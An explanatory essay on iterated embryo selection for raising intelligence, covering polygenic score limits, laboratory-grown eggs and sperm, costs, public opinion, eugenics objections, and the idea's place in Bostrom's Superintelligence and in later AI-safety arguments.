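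A further difficulty is that test makers define an IQ score by comparing a person with a sample of the population. An IQ of 190 corresponds to about one person in a billion, and an IQ of 215, which ten ideal rounds would give an average family, to about one in 100 trillion. No test can establish ranks like that. The evidence that higher scores matter in real life also stops at much lower scores. Hsu cites a long study of gifted children in which those who scored at the 1-in-10,000 level at age 13, equivalent to an IQ of about 156, later achieved more than others in the top 1 per cent. Above that level, a "gain of 115 points" is a sum of genetic effects, and we can infer little from it about what the person could do.

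### What breeders have achieved

Plant and animal breeders have often moved traits far outside their original range. Hsu cites an American experiment in which more than 100 generations of selection produced two strains of maize whose oil content differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay almost one a day. Branwen cites a fruit fly experiment that raised flying speed more than 85-fold. When the maize breeders reversed the direction of selection, oil content moved back, so a great deal of useful variation had survived.

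These results are strong evidence against the idea that selection soon runs out of variants, but weaker evidence about IES. Breeders can measure the trait in living plants and animals in each generation, and any combination of genes that works badly becomes apparent and is eliminated. An IES laboratory would have only predictions of the trait. Sparrow points out that embryos with lethal defects would fail along the way, which is a useful check, but a laboratory can't tell from a week-old embryo whether its brain will work well.

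Intelligence also has a different evolutionary history from egg-laying. A wild hen gains nothing from laying 300 eggs a year, so breeders had plenty of room to increase laying. Our ancestors presumably did benefit from being cleverer, so natural selection may already have made the easiest improvements. But food is now plentiful, so variants that once required too much energy might now be worth having.

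Gusev suggests in The Infinitesimal that the negative correlation between variants' effects in children and in their parents could mean that gains from selection partly reverse in later generations, but considers hidden errors in the scores more likely. Reversal through parenting wouldn't affect the middle rounds of IES, because those embryos never grow up to raise children. Errors in the scores would matter more, because the laboratory would select for the same errors in every round.

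### Weaker scores and lost variants

The ceilings of 65 and 130 points assume a perfect polygenic score. With the best score now sold, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 5.8 points before any correction for test reliability, so ten rounds of selection would gain at most 58.

Scores may also become less accurate with each round. Branwen estimates that only about a tenth of the variants in a typical score affect the trait themselves. The rest are markers that sit near a variant that does. When a parent makes an egg or sperm, paired chromosomes swap segments, which sometimes separates a marker from the variant near it. Livestock breeders deal with this by updating their scores with data from new animals. Branwen guesses that a human score would fall to about 10 per cent of its original power within five to ten generations. If it fell steadily to that level by the tenth round, the total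 gain with an initially perfect score would be about 47 points instead of 115.

That guess looks too pessimistic. Two places 100,000 DNA letters apart separate about once in 1,000 transmissions from parent to offspring, so 99 per cent of such pairs would still be together after ten rounds. Founders of mixed ancestry could be a bigger problem, because a marker that works in people of European ancestry may sit next to a different variant in people from elsewhere.

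Every round also discards some useful variants by accident. The geneticist Alan Robertson showed in 1960 that the total gain from selection on additive effects is less than 2 × Ne × the first round's gain. Ne, the effective population size, is roughly the number of parents who contribute equally to each generation. With a first-round gain of 11.5 points, the limit would be 46 points for a programme that kept only two parents per generation, and 1,150 points for one with an Ne of 50. Branwen notes that breeding experiments usually reach between a tenth and a third of Robertson's limit, which would be 115 to 380 points with an Ne of 50.

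Using only a few donors would also lead to inbreeding. Most people carry some variants that are harmful only in two copies, and children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies. Shulman and Bostrom therefore thought that IES would need either many donors or a lot of selection against these variants, which would leave less room to select for intelligence.

### Can laboratories make the eggs and sperm?

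By 2013 researchers had bred live mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, but in humans they had made only cells that resembled eggs and sperm. The Hinxton Group, an international panel on stem cell ethics, predicted in 2008 that human versions would be available within ten years, but they were not. Shulman and Bostrom quoted a more cautious estimate of "10 or even 50 years". Branwen lists further advances up to 2021 but describes use with human cells as "largely hypothetical". The median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the first live birth from such eggs or sperm in 2033, according to the undated entry on *iterated embryo selection*.

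IES requires the process to work five or ten times in a row, while a first birth would require it to work only once. Sparrow worries mainly about epigenetic marks, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. Cells grown in a dish can acquire the wrong tags, and errors too small to matter in one generation might build up over several. The body resets most of these tags when it makes eggs and sperm, so each round might clear the errors, but the reset can also go wrong. But Branwen points out that the middle generations need not be capable of becoming babies, as long as they yield usable stem cells.

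Many countries also forbid scientists to create embryos for research. Sparrow expected that pressure from infertile patients would weaken these bans, because doctors would have to test the new eggs and sperm by making embryos with them. Shulman and Bostrom thought the restrictions might mean that IES would first be used on a large scale in farm animals. That would test the technique on living animals before anyone tried it on people.

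### Whose children would they be?

Shulman and Bostrom warned that IES "would compromise the typical genetic relationship between parents and children". The 32 founders in the five-round plan would each supply about 3 per cent of the final embryo's DNA, the same share as a great-great-great-grandparent. Sparrow describes such children as "orphaned at conception", because their genetic parents would be embryos that never became people. The plan would not help infertile couples who want a child of their own. A couple could start with only their own cells, but inbreeding and Robertson's limit would then reduce the gain.

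A separate programme for each couple would also be very expensive. Branwen estimates that a gain of 15 points would cost roughly $144,000, assuming a weak score that adds 1.13 points per round and a cost of about $10,000 per round. It would take 13 rounds, or more than four years.

Shulman and Bostrom expected one programme to supply many families instead. Branwen calculates that a $100 million programme, spread over 52,000 IVF births, would cost about $2,000 per child. Parents could use eggs or sperm from the final generation much as they now use a donor's. One parent would still be the child's genetic parent, but the child would receive only half the gain, or about 57 points even if ten rounds delivered the full 115.

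## What part do the estimates play in Bostrom's Superintelligence?

The table of IQ gains also appears in Bostrom's (2014) book about AI, *Superintelligence*, where he argues that minds far more capable than ours are possible and could be dangerous. Chapter 2 covers five ways such minds might arise: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (running a digital copy of a particular brain), biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The table is in the section on biological cognition. Bostrom also discusses better nutrition there, which he expects to bring only modest gains, and genetic "spell-checking", the removal of the harmful mutations that everyone carries.

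By superintelligence Bostrom means, roughly, a system that is far more intelligent than humans in almost every area, as Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, paraphrases it. The argument that uses the table runs as follows:

1. Choosing among embryos can make children more intelligent on average than they would otherwise have been.
2. If laboratories repeat the selection over many generations, they could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.
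3. Such a population would be superintelligent, at least in a weak sense.
4. So biology could lead to superintelligence even if AI research stalled.
5. Other routes might also work, and the more routes there are, the likelier it is that one of them succeeds.

This argument works whether the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points or 6, so most disputes about a single round of selection hardly affect it. The claim about exceeding everyone who has ever lived requires much larger gains. If von Neumann was 6 SDs above the mean, his IQ was about 190. Ten rounds with the best polygenic score now on sale would add at most 58 points, bringing the child of an average family to only 158. A laboratory could start with gifted donors, but that would help less than their IQs suggest, because part of a high IQ comes from environment and luck. To pass von Neumann, it would still need a gain close to the ideal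 115 points.

According to the summary in *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks biological enhancement is likely to succeed through gradual progress in existing technologies, while the path to AI is less clear and may involve sudden jumps. Gradual progress is a fair description of ordinary embryo selection, but not of IES, which still needs a breakthrough in growing human eggs and sperm.

One participant in that discussion also objected that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". If two routes each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent if they are independent, but only 50 per cent if both depend on the same condition. Such a condition might exist, since Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that growing complexity could limit both computers and brains. Still, growing eggs in a dish and programming a computer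 are very different problems, so a biological route probably raises the overall chance of success more than a second software route would.

### One genius or a whole society?

A single person with an IQ of 215 would probably not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in almost every field. A participant in *SRG 4* imagined someone 3 SDs above von Neumann, who could perhaps master any one field better than anybody alive, but nobody has time to master them all.

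A society of such people comes closer, because its members could divide the fields among themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from the same reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in chapter 3. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't manage in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on problems that they can split into parts. A large enhanced population would be a collective superintelligence, and if its members could also follow ideas that no one today can grasp, it would partly be a quality superintelligence too.

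It isn't obvious how much a society gains from having more geniuses. A commenter in that discussion used four lists of major advances to measure scientific productivity, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others produce. Others thought the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, described how each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last. Greater ability is what science needs if the remaining problems are simply harder, but if the cause is poor organisation, a nation of von Neumanns would run into it too.

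### The second table

The effect of embryo selection on society depends on both how well it works and how many parents use it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore made a second table, which covers different combinations of selection strength and adoption rate.

A rough calculation shows why both matter. Out of one million children, about 1,350 normally score above 145. The table below shows how many would if some parents chose the best of ten embryos (an ideal gain of 11.5 points) or had a child from ten rounds of IES (an ideal gain of 115 points). The middle column allows for the slightly narrower spread of IQs among selected children.

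| Share of births | Children above 145, best of ten | Children above 145, ten rounds of IES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 0.25% | 1,365 | 3,850 |
| 10% | 1,940 | 101,000 |
| 90% | 6,700 | 900,000 |

If few parents used a single round of selection, nobody would notice the difference. If parents used selection for 10 per cent of births, selected children would make up more than a third of the top scorers. Iterated embryo selection would transform the top of the distribution even at one birth in 400, so Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on most parents approving.

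### Would parents use it?

Few people approved of selecting embryos for intelligence when Shulman and Bostrom wrote. Bostrom's slide presentation *Genetic Interventions* cites a 2004 survey in which 28 per cent of Americans approved of embryo selection for strength or intelligence, compared with 68 per cent for preventing a fatal childhood disease. Other surveys put approval of selection for intelligence at 13 and 19 per cent, according to *iterated embryo selection*. The 2004 survey's report, *Reproductive Genetic Testing*, found that only 40 per cent had heard of genetic testing of embryos, so many were judging something new to them.

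Shulman and Bostrom expected attitudes to embryo selection to change because attitudes to IVF had changed. In 1969, 18 per cent of Americans said they would use IVF if infertile. In 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, 53 per cent said so. The figures come from different pollsters, but the change is too large to dismiss. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because IVF gives infertile couples a child they couldn't otherwise have, whereas selection for IQ offers an advantage to a child the parents could have anyway.

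More recent surveys suggest a slower change. In a 2024 survey, about a third of Americans approved of using embryo tests to predict traits unrelated to disease, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*. In a study announced by the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026), Awad and colleagues found that over half of 1,467 Americans supported testing for non-medical traits. When participants chose between embryos, they relied on non-medical information about as much as on medical information. So people may use non-medical test results more readily than they approve of them, though these choices were hypothetical.

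Bostrom also predicted that many reluctant parents "might join the bandwagon" so that their children would not be at a disadvantage, in a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of human enhancement. Sparrow sees such competition as a reason for caution. In *Enhancement and obsolescence* he worries about an "enhanced rat race", in which each generation's improvements look outdated beside those of people born a few years later. He argues that it might be rational to prefer that some enhancements not be available.

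### Why machines still come first in the book

Bostrom never expected biology to produce the most powerful minds. Children take about 20 years to grow up, however quickly a laboratory breeds the embryos. In the surveys he cites in chapter 1, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, by 2040. Children selected as embryos in 2019, the start of Shulman and Bostrom's forecast window, would be about 20 in 2040. Bostrom thought the experts gave too little weight to much later dates, which left biology more time than the median suggests.

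Biological intelligence also has a much lower limit than machine intelligence. According to the figures in *Superintelligence 5*, computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons, and a computer's size isn't limited by a skull. Programmers can also copy a digital mind as often as they like, while every enhanced child needs a separate upbringing and education.

Enhanced people matter to the argument mainly because they might build superintelligent machines. Even someone who doubts that today's researchers could ever create human-level AI has to consider whether much cleverer ones could. So the biological route is partly an indirect way to reach machine superintelligence, and *SRG 4* lists among the book's conclusions that most of the paths probably end there.

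### Should people enhance humans first?

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom called this detour "perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence". He expected enhancement to bring AI sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, and he didn't think it would let people keep up with machines. But he thought it would be better on balance if "a more competent breed of human" managed the transition, even if it came sooner.

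MIRI had been less sure a year earlier. It thought IES and whole brain emulation might be the only two ways of enhancing human intelligence powerful enough to improve the odds of getting "Friendly AI", its term for safe and beneficial AI, before any other kind. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more careful. But MIRI thought that AI research in general was easier to divide among many people than safety research, so extra talent could speed it up more than safety research and leave less time to make AI safe.

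MIRI's worry seems to apply most to weak selection that many parents use, because that would add a large number of fairly bright researchers. A small group of extraordinary people might help more with problems that are hard to divide. But they might not choose to work on safety, and a participant in *SRG 4* pointed out that smarter people can have more dangerous ideas. Bostrom's case therefore depends on enhancement improving judgement as well as technical skill, and an IQ gain is weak evidence of better judgement.

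### Is this eugenics?

The New Atlantis article sees in iterated embryo selection (IES) "the enduring attraction of the old eugenic dream". Its main moral complaint is that selection treats a child as a product to design rather than a gift to love unconditionally. It also argues that defenders of voluntary enhancement worry only about state coercion and ignore prejudice and social pressure. Bostrom's bandwagon prediction supports the second complaint, since he expects adoption partly because of the pressure on reluctant parents.

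Other parts of the article are weaker. It describes Bostrom's goal as giving humans a chance against superintelligent robots, a goal he had explicitly rejected in 2014. It also objects that the genes of people alive today can't show what would make someone superhuman. But IES needs only new combinations of known variants, though their effects might not be additive.

Defenders of selection usually reply that it differs from historical eugenics. *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022) draws that distinction before listing many possible harms. Bostrom dismisses large-scale human breeding programmes in a single paragraph, because they would be slow and face major political and moral obstacles. People argued online about that paragraph after a critic claimed that the book had a whole chapter on selective breeding. A defender answered that only one of the chapter's five main sections concerns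 biological enhancement, and that Bostrom's aim there is to describe how superintelligence might arise, not to recommend it. The defender was right about the chapter, but Bostrom did recommend enhancement elsewhere, so his critics can reasonably treat it as something he favours.

Bostrom answers critics of enhancement with the reversal test, which he devised with the philosopher Toby Ord. Anyone who thinks that raising intelligence would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be good. A critic who thinks both would be bad needs to explain why the present level is about the best one. Bostrom lists possible answers, including the risks of the change and transition costs. The test is a good challenge to people who fear a more intelligent population, but it doesn't answer The New Atlantis's complaint about how parents would come to see their children, because that complaint is about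 the method of enhancement.

### The revival of the idea

By the mid-2020s some writers on AI risk were again proposing enhancement as a way to make AI safe. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, from late 2024, argues from the view that people alive now can't work out how to build general AI that leads to a good future. It proposes creating many people 7 SDs above the mean, a level about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. That is a gain of 105 IQ points, or just over nine ideal rounds of IES. *Biological superintelligence* goes further and suggests that enhanced or emulated brains could eliminate the problem of controlling AI if they arrive before human-level AI. A commenter replied that changing embryos would probably take too long.

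*How to Make Superbabies*, published in early 2025, renewed interest in the technology itself but favoured gene editing over selection. It estimates that selecting the best of 500 embryos would add about 12 IQ points, while making 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50. Technicians would edit stem cells, check the edits and turn the cells into an embryo, though that last step is still unproven in humans. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports that in 2026 Columbia University researchers edited early human embryos with much less chromosome damage, but that their technique isn't ready for use in reproduction.

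Unless AI development slows down for decades, enhanced children will grow up too late to guide it. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. If the first birth from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm comes in 2033, as forecasters on Metaculus expected, that child will turn 20 in 2053. In October 2026, researchers announced that they had treated a patient with a virus designed by AI, according to a New York Times report listed by the Center for Genetics and Society. The oldest known child born after polygenic selection was six.
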